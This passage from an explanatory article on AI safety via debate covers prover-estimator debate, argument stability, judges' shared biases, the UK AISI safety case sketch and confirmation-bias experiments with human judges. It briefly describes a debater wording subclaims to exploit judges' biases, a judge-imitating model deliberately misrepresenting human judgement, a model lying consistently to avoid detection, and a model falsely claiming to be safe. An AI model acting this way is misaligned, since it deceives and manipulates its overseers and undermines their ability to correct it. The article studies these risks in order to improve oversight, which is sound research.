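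P(the whole is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε,

however the errors are related. A lower ρ means a sturdier argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose 60 out of 90 studies do. The majority disappears only if at least 15 of those 60 are wrong, so ρ is 60/15 = 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. For an argument with 100 steps that must all hold, ρ is 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step could mean a 100% chance that the conclusion is wrong.

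Each round counts ρ times as much as the one before, so that an honest Alice can recover her earlier losses once Bob or the human judge tells the truth. But this makes her guaranteed reward small in deep debates. With a ρ of 4 and a tree of depth 5, it is only 1/4⁶ = 1/4,096, and training would have to detect a difference that small even though the reward from the last round alone can be as large as 1.

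If Alice cannot find a stable argument, the protocol tends to reject her answer even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that stability is needed for the protocol to be useful but not for it to be safe, since a dishonest Alice gains nothing by giving an unstable argument. The proof published in 2025 defined stability incorrectly, and three new co-authors found and corrected the error in a July 2026 revision.

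The guarantee also assumes that Alice can answer every subclaim in her honest argument and that she cannot hide what she knows from Bob. Irving wrote in online comments that this should be possible if the two are similar models and Bob can see Alice's context or reasoning. A much stronger Alice might find arguments that Bob could not handle.

The protocol is more useful the more often true answers have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, prove that such arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence, but leave open how often there is enough. Barnes replied that the technical work was impressive but should not much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, because she did not think it solved her original examples. She acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by using more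 independent lines of evidence.

### The judgements that remain

The human judge still has to decide the final claim. In the mathematical version, a fixed rule compares Bob's estimate for a claim with his estimates for its parts. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's simplified account, the judge makes this comparison in every round. For a question like whether the research report is trustworthy, no rule determines how probable the conclusion should be if the experiment is 60% likely to be relevant. The judge would have to decide whether the estimates are consistent, which is the same step that amplification leaves unsplit.

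Someone also has to decide whether the evidence is independent. The ten papers that share one unproven theory, for example, could be mistaken for a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving consider it an open problem whether a person who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent.

Words can also change meaning between subclaims, as "the iceberg" did in the physics debates. Prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination to catch this. UK AISI notes this gap in its 2025 sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a particular AI system is safe enough to use. UK AISI hopes a later protocol can combine prover-estimator debate with cross-examination.

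### Errors that judges share

UK AISI's safety case sketch covers an AI system that is trained by debate and does safety research inside an isolated data centre. It compares debate with a process far too long to run, in which judges consider the whole tree of arguments instead of one path. The safety case has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this full process, and that the full process gives true answers. If the judges share a bias, the full process can give wrong answers, and even a perfect debate will reproduce them.

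The sketch's assumption of "good human input" is therefore mainly about systematic errors. UK AISI expects this assumption to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish. Developers could run trial debates on questions with known answers, but judges who do well in mathematics may do badly on questions where nobody can check their decisions. Developers would also need an AI model to imitate the judges, because training involves too many debates for people to judge them all. That model might misrepresent human judgement, possibly on purpose.

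In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner described how a debater could exploit a shared bias. Suppose judges find claims probable when they sound positive and improbable when they sound negative. Alice writes the subclaims, so she can word them to get the judgements she wants. Bob could give the probabilities he expects the judges to give instead of the true ones. But if the judges' answers are inconsistent, his will be too, and Alice benefits from the inconsistency.

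Irving accepted that bias is "a big issue", though he thought some protocols might withstand certain kinds of systematic error. One idea in UK AISI's sketch is to let debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. This might stop Alice's tactic, but someone would have to recognise the bias first. Irving mentioned that people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes, a bias that would affect safety research in particular.

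### Checking an answer one has already seen

Judges may also lean towards whatever answer the AI system has given. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Confirmation bias*, using two experiments on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They told participants that the AI model was right most of the time but not always, and it was right on 75% of the questions.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions before and after talking to a language model. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have done better by always accepting the model's own answer. Half of them had first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. Reading these made no significant difference to their overall accuracy, but it made them more accurate when the model was wrong, which is when oversight matters. This last result comes from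 an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating.

Each person saw one question that the model had earlier answered wrong, and 72 of the 192 people answered it correctly. In 20 of these 72 cases, the model had changed its answer and argued for the right one. In 40, people had caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from its replies, or both. Catching contradictions would work less well against a model that had learned to lie consistently.

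The second experiment gave people far more time, with 106 freelancers each judging 48 questions over several weeks and doing about 20 minutes of online research per question. All saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4. Half also received a list of smaller questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer. For a Lojban translation, the list suggested looking up the exact meaning of the two words that differed between the options.

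The smaller questions did not help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without them. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better ones might have helped. On average, people in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. In the second wave of the experiment, this happened despite a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

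Recchia and colleagues suggest that people found support for some of the claims in the explanation and took it as support for the conclusion. This is a particular danger with decomposition, because a wrong answer can contain many true claims, and verifying each one may make the answer more convincing. Misleading search results could also explain some of the increase, since the questions GPT-4 got wrong may have been ones on which online sources mislead non-experts too. Ten people who did the research without seeing an AI answer were right 73% of the time, but the group was too small to separate the two explanations.

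These results also set a higher standard for debate experiments. In many earlier tests, researchers compared debate with a single AI adviser told to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Someone who always believed that adviser would be right only 50% of the time. If the adviser instead gives its own best answer and is right 75% of the time, debate is worth the effort only if it makes judges right more than 75% of the time. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which an oversight method had beaten consulting a modern frontier model that gave its own best answer.

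Hiding the model's answer from the judge would reduce the bias, but judges can sometimes guess it. For example, a judge deciding whether a powerful model is telling the truth about its goals already knows that the model will claim to be safe, and may be inclined to believe this claim because the model is usually right about other things.
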